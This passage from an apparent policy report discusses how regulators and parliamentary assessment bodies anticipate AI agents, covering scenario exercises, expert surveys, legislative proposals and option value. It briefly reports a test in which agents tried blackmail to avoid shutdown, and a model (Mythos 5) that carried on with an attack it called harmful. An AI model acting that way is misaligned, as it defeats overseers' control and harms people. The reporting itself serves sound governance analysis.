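The staff began by listing what might drive the technology, such as the cost of training models, the price of computing power, investment, and employers' hopes of cutting labor costs. They then chose two variables, how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them, because each would have a large effect on the regulator's work and could plausibly turn out high or low. Combining high and low values of each gave four futures. For each future, the staff described who would use agents, what would go wrong, and what work would reach the regulator.

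| Future | Adoption | Capability | Main source of harm | Work for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | A few organisations give agents tasks they cannot do | A manageable number of complaints and data breaches |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | High | Low | Frequent errors and careless deployment | Constant complaints of increasingly familiar kinds |
| Agents in waiting | Low | High | People misuse agents that work well | Few cases, but complex and all different |
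| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents invade privacy while working as intended, or users misuse them | Constant, complex cases in which mistakes are hard to find |

The returns agent with the two kettles belongs in the "Just good enough to be everywhere" scenario, where it sends parcels, and sometimes personal details, to the wrong people. In the "Ubiquitous agents" scenario, it would never confuse the two orders, but it might quietly build a profile of the customer's mother.

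The ICO concluded that it should track how fast organisations adopt agents and in which sectors. The staff it needs would also depend on which future occurs, although the ICO didn't discuss hiring. It would need many caseworkers to handle a large number of similar complaints, but a small team of specialists to handle a few unusual cases.

In both low-adoption futures, some employees use agents without telling their employers. A low official adoption rate might therefore mean that few people use agents, or that many use them secretly. The ICO would need some way to detect secret use, or it could underestimate how many people use agents.

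The exercise has a bigger weakness. The ICO counted reliability and alignment as parts of capability, and assumed that developers would have made some progress in controlling agents in the high-capability futures. It acknowledged that these things might not improve together, but the grid has no place for an agent that is very capable and poorly controlled. Mythos 5 was such an agent in UK AISI's July 2026 test. Had the ICO used capability and control as its variables, that future would have had its own box. (The ICO's choice is still understandable, because adoption largely determines how many complaints a privacy regulator receives.)

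Scenarios also go out of date. In its report, the ICO promised to explore the next two to five years, but the people it consulted found it hard to say what agents would look like more than two years ahead. The ICO set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every task, and assumed that agents would not radically speed up AI research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic has since cast doubt on the assumption about research speed. It would be hard for the ICO to defend leaving faster research out of its next exercise, even if doing so once was reasonable.

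### Asking experts where they disagree

The people who write scenarios choose the variables, so they may overlook whatever they don't already worry about. A Delphi study can bring in other opinions. Experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel, see a summary of the answers, and then answer again. The usual aim is a consensus forecast, but a policy Delphi is meant to find out what the experts disagree about and why.

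Ojanen and colleagues published a policy Delphi on European AI governance in December 2025, using surveys from the spring and summer of 2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most participants were academics, EU policymakers, or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second. The first round mainly covered how likely and how desirable various developments were, and the second covered particular policies.

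Unlike in the usual method, the organisers let new people join in the second round and gave the panel only a general summary of the earlier answers. This brought in more opinions, but made it impossible to tell from the study whether the experts changed their minds after hearing from one another.

In the first round, 81 per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. In the second, 80 per cent opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself. Respondents also rated six options for keeping the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changed. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 84 per cent rating it as important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last, although the EU favours them.

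The panel also wanted some outcomes that it did not expect. For instance, 86 per cent thought strong global governance of AI by 2030 was desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it was likely.

The experts split over whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should concentrate on the most advanced systems. Eleven of 19 experts (58 per cent) thought the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly. The organisers classed this as no consensus, though one more person in favour would have made it a "low consensus". With so few people, the labels matter much less than the reasons the experts gave.

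Ojanen and colleagues accept that the shortage of industry members may have made the panel more favourable to regulation. The panel also answered before agents were widely used, so its answers provide little evidence about them. The finding about enforcement is probably more durable, since a law without staff to enforce it will fail however the technology changes.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

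An institution can write scenarios and survey experts for years without anybody acting differently. The best evidence that such work can change behaviour comes from Erik Fisher, a colleague of Guston's. Over 33 months in one laboratory, he developed a set of questions to help researchers think about their decisions as they made them. He then wanted to know whether the method would work elsewhere and in less time.

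Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe how ten doctoral students in the social sciences and humanities each joined two comparable laboratories in different places. Other researchers did similar studies. Fisher's final report to the National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces, covers 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

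Ideally, the visitor stayed for twelve weeks. The visitor watched the work and met regularly with a researcher to discuss what the researcher was trying to do, what problems had come up, what the researcher could do differently and whom the work might affect. The visitor did not arrive with a list of ethical topics, and the researchers decided for themselves whether to change anything.

Many researchers at first said there was nothing to discuss. The director of one laboratory told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later said, "I guess this really is a decision!" at the end of a session with the questions.

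In 93 per cent of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently. The visitors recorded more discussion of values in 83 per cent, and practical changes to procedures or research direction in 66 per cent. Practical changes varied with how the visitors used the questions. All eleven visitors who used them often recorded such changes. Another eleven used them occasionally, and Fisher's percentages imply that about nine of those recorded changes. None of the eight who did not structure their conversations around the questions recorded any.

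This evidence for the questions is weaker than it looks, because the visitors chose whether to use them. Regular interviews are easier to arrange in a friendly laboratory, where people may also be readier to change. Fisher also had no comparison group of laboratories without a visitor, and researchers adjust their procedures all the time, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The visitors were also recording the effects of their own work, which gave them a reason to notice successes.

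Some of the changes had little to do with society. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, which may help persuade other laboratories to take part. But the results don't show that anyone avoided harm, because they cover only what happened in the laboratory and not how the resulting products later affected people.

The studies show that researchers will often discuss social questions during ordinary work, and that this need not slow them down. It is less clear that the method would work in an AI company racing its rivals. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein note in *From Affect to Action* that people in this role tend to become either adversarial outsiders or co-opted insiders. A visitor who needs the company's permission to stay would be under particular pressure to become an insider.

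### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann thinks that many attempts to look ahead do more harm than good. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common trick of argument. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as scientists finding a way to stop ageing. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating it as urgent and accusing anyone who doubts the research of letting people die. The writer has gone from saying it might happen to assuming it will, without giving any evidence.

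Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) gives an example of how it is wasted. Ethicists were fascinated by brain implants that might one day read thoughts, and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip wanted somebody to check the promises people made for nanotechnology, but found few institutions with any reason to do so. For AI, METR and UK AISI now do some of that checking.

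Dismissing a future as incredible is also a kind of forecast, and it can be wrong, as one of Nordmann's own examples shows. His list of speculative futures included machines so independent that criminal law might have to hold them responsible. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking readers to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by the middle of the century. Anyone who had started work on the law of machine agency in 2007 would be in demand today. Nordmann's point about attention still holds, since unlimited lifespans remain as remote as he thought.

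In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann discusses anticipatory governance and argues that people can prepare without knowing anything about the future. Firefighters, for example, train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station because that could happen in the world as it is now. He thinks that focusing on the future can even make people overlook the present. Fracking, an old idea, surprised energy policy experts who were watching the latest research. Nordmann would keep scenarios, but as proposals that people can accept or reject, so that nobody mistakes them for futures already taking shape.

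### Lazar's reply

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defends looking ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He concedes that people are bad at predicting how a technology will change society overall. He therefore proposes considering only futures within a "technological horizon", those that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and the society that will use it. Within that horizon, people can ask what new dangers and opportunities would arise if agents gained a particular ability.

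Lazar's main example is agents. They may stall for years because they remain unreliable, come to match a competent person at a computer, or go far beyond that. His argument does not depend on which of these happens. A few large technology companies already control the platforms on which agents would work, so capable agents would tend to give those companies more power. He presents this as one pressure among many, and other things could offset it.

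He also explains why AI needs this work more than many technologies do. Progress is fast, a new model can reach millions of people through a software update, and the outcomes could be very good or very bad. Developers can also still change how agents behave, whereas an ethicist who worries about human cloning can do little except argue for or against it.

Lazar's reply to the complaint that worrying about future agents wastes attention is only partly convincing. He says that whether one concern crowds out another is an empirical question. That is fair for public debate, where worry about future agents might make people more interested in present ones. But a regulator has a fixed number of staff, so work on one concern can take time from another. Congressional committee chairs disliked the list of long-range priorities drawn up by the director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because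 each study on it could displace one they had requested.

Lazar is less convincing when he says that conditional claims cannot plausibly add to hype, because Nordmann complained that people forget the condition. Even if Lazar writes a careful "if", a newspaper may leave it out. The best protection is to say what would have to happen first and how anyone could tell that it was happening.

Lazar's evidence that early warnings work is also weaker than he suggests. He points out that biased algorithms have so far done less harm than the research might have led people to fear, and credits the researchers who warned about them. The researchers probably helped, but harm would also have been lower than expected if they had exaggerated the danger.

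It is hard to say exactly where the horizon lies. Lazar suspects that even AI that transforms all of society falls within it, because such systems will probably resemble today's and come from the same companies. He accepts that experts disagree. The horizon probably varies with what is being forecast. The ICO's contacts could not say what agents would look like in three years, but it is already clear that a country would be vulnerable if most of its agents ran on one company's model.

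### When a scenario is useful

An institution can judge a set of scenarios by how they change what it does, but not by whether they come true, because they contradict one another. A useful scenario changes a decision, points to an early sign to watch for, or shows that a power will be needed that nobody has.

The ICO's exercise is strongest on early signs, because it identified adoption by sector as one. It would have been more useful if the ICO had also said what level of adoption would make it act, for instance by moving staff. It is harder to find a decision that the exercise changed. The ICO was preparing a statutory code of practice on AI at the time, but it committed to little beyond saying that the issues it had found would "help inform future policy thinking".

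A scenario can reveal that no authority has the power to respond to a problem. Suppose that most pharmacies in a country let agents order their medicines, and that nearly all of these agents run on the same model. A false report of a shortage appears online. The agents all order extra stock, and by evening the hospitals are running out. Officials can ask who could make the agents stop without knowing how likely this is. The medicines regulator may have authority over the pharmacies but none over the company that runs the model. The data protection regulator has no grounds to act because no personal data is involved. If officials cannot name an authority that could act within hours, they have found a gap in their powers. The scenario also suggests an early warning sign, the share of orders that come from agents running on one model, which somebody would have to start measuring.

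The German office's study of a long power cut was similarly useful, because a parliament can learn what would fail in a blackout without knowing when one will happen.

Scenarios help less with ignorance, because nobody can describe an outcome that nobody has thought of. But some preparations work against more dangers than the one that prompted them. An authority that can halt the pharmacies' agents during a false shortage could also halt them during a failure that no scenario included, if it has enough staff to notice the failure in time.

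## What have assessment bodies found about AI agents, and are they fast enough?

Parliaments' assessment bodies noticed AI agents early but have published little on them beyond short papers. The German office, its Austrian counterpart and GAO each wrote one between February and September 2025. In June 2026 the Bundestag approved a new study, which could take until the end of 2027.

### The short papers of 2025

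The German office's brief, *Large Action Models* (Hille, 2025), came first. Hille expected people to speak a command to their phones and let an agent do the tapping and scrolling. Hille warned that such an assistant would build a detailed profile of its user, and thought the technology was changing too fast for anyone to judge its effect on people's problem-solving skills or freedom of choice. Such briefs are about ten pages long, and TAB (2025) hopes they will prompt party groups and committees to propose deeper studies.

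The Austrian parliament gets similar notes from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which works on them with researchers in Karlsruhe. ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), a six-page note from May, describes agents as generative AI's step from talking to doing. It warns that the underlying models still produce made-up facts and reason poorly, which matters more when a program books a flight than when it only suggests one. To be useful, an agent also needs access to its user's diary, emails and payment details. The user cannot easily check whether the agent chose the cheapest flight or one sold by its developer's business partner. It is also unclear who bears the loss if an agent makes a payment the user never intended, or even which contracts an agent can validly conclude.

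ITA also judged that the EU's AI Act covers agents, though probably not as high-risk systems in general, and that the Act might ban an agent that exploited vulnerable people. The Digital Markets Act, which legislators wrote with voice assistants like Siri in mind, already lists "virtual assistants", so the EU could in principle regulate a dominant supplier of agents much as it regulates a dominant search engine. ITA recommended a quick survey of liability and consumer protection and, if that showed no need for new law, at least clear official guidance for firms and consumers. It also proposed continuous monitoring, starting with a short study.

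In September 2025, GAO gave the US Congress a two-page paper on AI agents. GAO described agents as limited to specific purposes, such as writing software and driving vehicles, and cited a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It ended with three questions for policymakers: how to evaluate agents before use, how to monitor them afterwards, and how they will affect jobs. These are good questions for a member of Congress to ask at a hearing, but GAO offered no policy options.

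The new German study, on the potential and risks of AI agents, is one of twelve that the Bundestag's research committee approved on 24 June 2026, according to TAB. Members of the Bundestag had sent in around 50 proposals that spring, and the committee approved three full projects and nine compact studies. TAB will work through them one after another until the end of 2027 and will hire outside experts for some of the analysis.

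| Body | Date | Length | What it offers legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| German office, brief | February 2025 | About 10 pages | Ideas for further study |
| Austria (ITA) | May 2025 | 6 pages | Guidance, monitoring and a short study |
| GAO | September 2025 | 2 pages | Three questions, no options |
| German office, study | Approved June 2026, due by end of 2027 | Not announced | Not yet known |

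### Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the European Parliament

Other European bodies have mostly addressed agents indirectly. EPTA's *Documents* page lists its members' seven newest projects, and only the German one is about agents. The two Dutch projects are about convenience and digital autonomy, and the latest Swiss brief on the page is about social scoring.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) published 15 briefings between 11 May and 16 July 2026, on subjects from vapes to hydrogen pipelines. The closest to AI agents was a briefing on using AI to defend against cyberattacks. POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) had already covered AI at work.

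British regulators have paid agents more attention. The Information Commissioner published its scenarios, and by April 2026 it had produced a paper on the future of agents with the competition, financial and communications regulators. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises that paper. In February a member of the House of Lords asked the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology how it had assessed the risks of businesses' agents. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records a session on agents and other new kinds of AI, held by an informal group of members of both houses of Parliament. The contributors included a software company's chief AI officer and a partner in a law firm, who know the subject well but whose firms may do better under some rules than others.

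In answers to MPs' questions about AI assistants, the Dutch government named loss of control, the collection of personal data and unclear responsibility as risks (Tweede Kamer, 2026). *Mapping the digital future of the Netherlands* (TNO Vector, 2026) also covers agents, among fourteen technologies, but TNO is a research organisation, not the parliament's assessment body. The European Parliament's research service expects agents to speed up and enlarge AI's effects on jobs (EPRS, 2026). It says the evidence so far shows only early signs, because most employers still use AI to help with existing work and have not reorganised it.

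Ministers and regulators have answered questions about agents within their own responsibilities faster than most assessment bodies have. But a data protection regulator has no particular reason to compare, say, a new liability law with compulsory insurance. An assessment body could make that comparison for a parliament, but none of these papers does.

### From 1 to 79 per cent in eight months

The ARC-AGI-3 test gives some idea of how quickly the field is moving. It consists of small games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games, while the most advanced models scored under 1 per cent.

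Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Those eight months are less than half the time the German programme has to run from its approval. A researcher who described in March how badly agents handled unfamiliar tasks would probably have had to rewrite the chapter before the report was finished. Games are not office work, though, and scores often jump once developers focus on a particular test. A parliament can learn little from the result about how much harm agents do, but it is a good reason not to base a two-year study on agents' current limitations.

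The Austrian system is also slow to correct itself. Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* that ITA reviews its notes every 18 months. The note on agents was not among those updated in May 2026 and would come due in November, so nearly all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fell between two scheduled reviews. ITA looks for developments that will unfold over about ten years. That timescale suits the quantum sensors and large heat pumps in the same report much better than it suits agents.

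Assessment bodies can work faster when members of parliament want them to. The Bundestag commissioned a study of language models in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*). Its technology assessment office published the study that April. The study explained the technology, its possible uses and its limits, which was probably what members most needed at the time.

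AI might speed up assessment too, but the German office has seen only modest gains. In one trial, staff used machine learning to find themes in more than 1.2 million newspaper articles and social media posts. In another, they had three chatbots review a draft, one as a scientific adviser, one as a policy adviser and one as a panel of citizens. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and hype, but they also praised too much, missed things and sometimes added unrequested political recommendations. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) found that AI saved time on translations and other small repetitive tasks, but had not yet saved much time overall on complex work because people had to check the results. The trials used 2025's tools, so this finding may soon be out of date.

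### Which statements aged

ITA's remark about reasoning went out of date fastest, within two months. In May 2025 it wrote that logical thinking was not exactly a strength of generative AI, and cited a study in which models did poorly on problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad. That was a fair description of the evidence, but in July models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

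GAO's statement that agents were limited to specific purposes did not stay accurate much longer. By November 2026, the best models could learn to play most games in a set they had never seen. Hille's brief focused on "large action models" that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, but most current agents use a language model with tools attached. All three papers were weakest in describing what the technology was or could not do.

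ITA's broader warning about reliability has held up better than the reason it gave. The note also pointed out that a model's written reasoning often does not match its answer. Mythos 5 was far more capable than anything available in May 2025, but in UK AISI's replays it could still describe an attack as harmful and carry on with it.

The legal and commercial questions persist. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper by legal and policy scholars, still treats agency, contract and liability law as open problems, and the Dutch government, in its answers, raises the same concerns about personal data and responsibility as the Austrians did. ITA had said it was not quite clear which laws apply to agents. The European Commission addressed that question for the AI Act only in August 2026, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* In *Dispatch from Brussels*, Maiziere (2026) notes that the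 Commission begins this guidance by conceding that "AI agent" has no legal definition.

Better models will not determine whose interests an agent serves. An agent that never confuses two kettles could still steer a customer towards the one whose maker pays the agent's developer, and it might do so more successfully than a less capable agent.

But it is easy to overrate these papers for having lasted. Events can overturn a claim such as "agents reason poorly", while a question such as "who pays?" stays current until someone answers it, which ITA could not do in six pages.

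### What a slow study should cover

A study that takes eighteen months should therefore spend most of its time on the questions that have stayed relevant. It could establish who bears the loss under current German law when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, whether insurers would cover that loss, and who holds the records a customer would need to prove what happened. It could then set out the options, such as making the firm that deploys the agent liable by default, and estimate who would gain and lose from each.

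Late work of this kind may still be useful. The first deepfakes appeared in 2017, and the German office's compact study of them came out years later. The technology had improved enormously by then, but legislators had not closed all the gaps in the law, and according to TAB the study examined such gaps.

The study has to cover what agents can do, because its legal advice depends on it. A liability rule that works when a person approves each purchase may fail when nobody does. The study could state such points as conditions ("if firms stop checking individual purchases, this option no longer works") and put current test results in a dated annex that staff can replace every few months. Members could then see which developments would overturn the advice.

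An assessment is fast enough if it arrives before the decision it is meant to inform. A good study published at the end of 2027 would be in time for a law that takes as long to negotiate as the AI Act did, but too late for a minister who has to decide this winter whether agents may handle benefit claims.

### How government AI institutes differ

A small parliamentary office like Germany's is not equipped to test the most advanced models, so up-to-date test results would probably have to come from somewhere else. UK AISI can test them because it employs technical specialists who run models through tasks, in some cases before release. It could therefore investigate Mythos 5's July 2026 attack itself, while a parliamentary office would have had to wait for somebody else to publish.

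The institute does study some social effects. Its researchers helped to write *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. But most of its published work concerns capabilities, safeguards and security. The institute seldom examines who should pay for an agent's mistakes or how agents affect competition between firms, and it does not normally set out legislative options for members of parliament.

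This is partly because the institute belongs to a government department. An opposition MP cannot commission a study from it, whereas a Bundestag committee can commission one from the German office. The same department promotes AI, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. There is no evidence that this has changed a test result, but a parliament might reasonably want a second opinion.

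The institute has good access to AI models, but developers could reduce it. The government set the institute up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. It sometimes needs more than a paying customer gets, such as access to a model with its safety filters off, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less next time. So far this dependence has not stopped the institute from publishing detailed and embarrassing findings about Mythos 5. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can use the AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and can fine a developer that refuses.

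The two kinds of body could help each other. For example, an assessment body could work out what the results of UK AISI's replays mean for a law that excuses firms if they gave their agents clear instructions.

### GAO's unit and the cut that failed

The United States has tried to rebuild its capacity for technology assessment inside GAO. GAO had produced occasional technology assessments since 2002, and in January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, it set up a unit for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO's plan that spring allowed the unit to grow to about 140 staff, close to OTA's old limit on permanent employees. But the unit also audits federal science programmes, which OTA did not do, so its size overstates how much technology assessment Congress gets. Its two-page publication on agents is one of its shortest, and its longer reports often include policy options.

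In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. GAO had already found that the Trump administration was unlawfully withholding money Congress had approved, and several Republicans had criticised GAO for this finding. The Senate's version left the budget unchanged, and so did the law Congress passed in November.

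An assessment unit inside a large agency like GAO is harder to eliminate than OTA was, because members of both parties rely on GAO's audits. But the unit can lose funding in a dispute unrelated to technology. If the House committee had succeeded, the unit would probably have shrunk along with the rest of GAO, however good its work was.

### Three plans for Congress

Two of the current plans are bills that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) drafted in 2026 and offered to members of Congress to introduce. Congress created the commission, which thinks members lack the expertise to legislate on emerging biotechnology.

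NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's unit into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. At the start of each Congress, the unit would have to tell every member which technologies it could analyse for them. This small change is sensible because many members in 1995 had barely heard of OTA. The head of GAO would still run the unit and appoint its director.

NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an office, along with stronger teams at GAO and the Congressional Research Service, rather than a new OTA. Under the draft, congressional leaders would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from each agency, for a renewable five-year term. Any member could ask for an assessment, which most members could not do at OTA. The adviser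 could also lend staff to committees and help them hire their own experts.

The draft has two weaknesses. Either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution, so a majority in one house could dismiss someone whose findings it disliked. OTA's board, split evenly between the parties, gave better protection. The office would also have to hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, but it would not have to invite anyone else.

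The third plan is to bring back OTA under a new name. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in late October to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a co-sponsor. The office would follow important trends, coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and answer members' questions within two weeks. Its staff might include scientists on leave from universities or companies for up to a year.

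The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, less than a third of OTA's last budget even before adjusting for inflation. When Takano introduced the bill, Congress had about two months left to pass it, and similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses. If this one fails too, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Do members want the advice?

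Supporters argue that Congress will otherwise get its advice from the companies it is supposed to regulate. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes lobbyists for large AI companies taking draft bills around Congress. One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member without technical staff would find it hard to judge whether that threshold is reasonable, or whether anyone could show in advance that a model met it. The second question seems particularly important because so little can be measured about severe harm from agents. Kohn also quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying that Congress must "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate meaningfully.

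Sceptics can argue that GAO and the Congressional Research Service already do this work, and that a third office would compete with them for the same small budget. The National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 advice supports this view. Ignorance is also probably not the main reason Congress has not passed a major law on AI agents. Members disagree about how much to trust the companies, whether to override state laws and how much risk to accept in a race with China. Better advice would inform those disagreements but wouldn't end them.

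Erica Goldman wants Congress to rebuild OTA, but she thinks its supporters worry too much about the supply of advice. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she argues that the old office closed because too few members ever used it. She draws on the policy scholars David Cash and William Clark, who found that advice affects decisions only if people see it as credible, legitimate and relevant to what they are deciding, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually harm the others. Goldman thinks OTA earned trust but never became relevant enough to ordinary members.

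The contrast between the German office and the Danish board mostly supports her, but NSCEB describes growing demand in Congress for scientific expertise. Both may be right, because a member who wants a quick explanation of AI agents before a hearing will not necessarily fight for the budget of the office that provides it.

The two-week deadline in Takano's bill would probably bring in more users. It would also make the new office look more like the Congressional Research Service, and that resemblance was part of OTA's trouble. Two weeks is enough to explain what the latest agents can do, but not to work out who should pay for their mistakes. To do both, the office would need permanent staff as well as visitors on one-year leave, and more than $6 million.

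## Which decisions about AI agents can be undone, and what is that worth?

A minister who has to decide this winter whether AI agents may handle benefit claims cannot wait for a study due at the end of 2027, but she can ask how hard it would be to reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong. Collingridge thought that people who cannot foresee a technology's effects should judge their choices largely by how easily they can be reversed.

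Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes Collingridge's criteria for a decision that is easy to correct: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can fix it quickly and cheaply. Sending a customer the wrong kettle meets all three criteria, because the customer complains within days and a second parcel solves the problem. An agent that pays slightly too little into someone's pension each month fails the first, because the saver may not notice for thirty years.

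Collingridge also advised choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open, which he regarded as equivalent. Genus and Stirling describe a rule from the same book that favours options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what it would cost to correct a mistake. Less money is then wasted if the decision proves wrong. A ministry that rents an agent by the month can drop it more easily than one that has spent five years building its own. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive. Many small units, for example, lose the economies of scale of a few large ones. So the minister also needs some idea of how much flexibility is worth.

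### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave economists a way to value being able to undo a decision. In the simplest version of their model, a landowner must decide whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it permanently. An owner who waits may learn how valuable the wild land is before choosing, while one who has already built can't act on that information. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The economist Claude Henry published the same idea in the same year.

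Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as a difference between two averages. In simplified form:

option value = E[max(0, G)] − max(0, E[G])

G is the gain or loss from going ahead later, zero is the value of not going ahead, and E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who learns G before choosing gets the amount on the left of the minus sign, while someone who knows only the average gets the amount on the right. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns G is free to ignore it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used only the average.

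Suppose the minister's decision covers two periods. Using agents brings a benefit of 10 in each, but there is a 0.2 probability that the second period brings a loss of 60 instead. If the decision is irreversible, the ministry cannot withdraw the agents, whatever it learns. It can keep the ability to withdraw them for an extra cost of 1.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
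| Irreversible use | 10 | 8 − 12 = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible use, all harmful cases caught in time | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Reversible use, half of harmful cases caught in time | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 11 |
| Trial at one tenth scale that reveals the truth | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The 8 comes from an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10, and the 12 from a 20 per cent chance of losing 60. A ministry that waits and learns nothing won't use agents in the second period either, because it would lose 4 on average.

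The option value of waiting is therefore 8, the difference between waiting with and without the information. But waiting is worth only 2 more than irreversible use, because the ministry gives up the first period's benefit. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused these two quantities. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which must then be weighed against its costs.

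The example assumes that amounts in both periods count equally, that the ministry cares only about averages, that the first period does no harm, and that stopping in time prevents the whole loss. The case for delay is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, and does not always hold when a government can choose how much to adopt. The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the probability of harm. A known probability would make this a case of risk, but severe harm from agents is mostly a matter of uncertainty, where the probability is unknown.

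The choice between irreversible use and waiting depends heavily on the probability of harm. If the truth will emerge anyway, waiting is better only when that probability is above one in six. An estimate of 20 per cent therefore favours waiting and an estimate of 15 per cent favours going ahead, but nobody can estimate the danger from agents that precisely. Reversible use with sure detection beats waiting whatever the probability, and beats irreversible use unless the probability is below one in sixty. Reversibility is attractive mainly because it makes the decision depend much less on the probability of harm.

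The value of reversible use depends on how many harmful cases the ministry catches in time. If it catches none, reversible use is worth only 5, less than irreversible use, because the ministry has paid for the option to withdraw and never used it. If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, the ministry would have to catch more than 92 per cent of harmful cases for reversible use to be worth more than waiting for the truth. Missed harm also lowers the value of the trial, which falls from 9 to 3 if the trial wrongly clears half of the harmful cases and the ministry then cannot withdraw.

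### Does the truth emerge without use?

Waiting is worth 8 if people can learn about a technology without using it, and nothing if they can learn only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann point out that biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land, while an oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil. The case for some use is stronger when people have no other way to learn.

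Laboratory tests and real use both matter for learning about agents. Researchers learned a lot from UK AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident without involving any customers. But laboratory tests are unlikely to show how claimants respond when an agent rejects their claims, or what happens when claimants' own agents start sending appeals.

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a potentially dangerous technology, partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers over time, and find that adoption should start slowly and speed up. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from real use, and finds that faster adoption is generally better because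 it reveals harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning. Learning by use risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the gains.

These models are theoretical, so they cannot establish which kind of learning dominates for AI agents. Gans's argument also holds only if someone monitors the agents. A ministry that uses agents for two years without checking their decisions will have taken the risk but learned very little.

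### A single action

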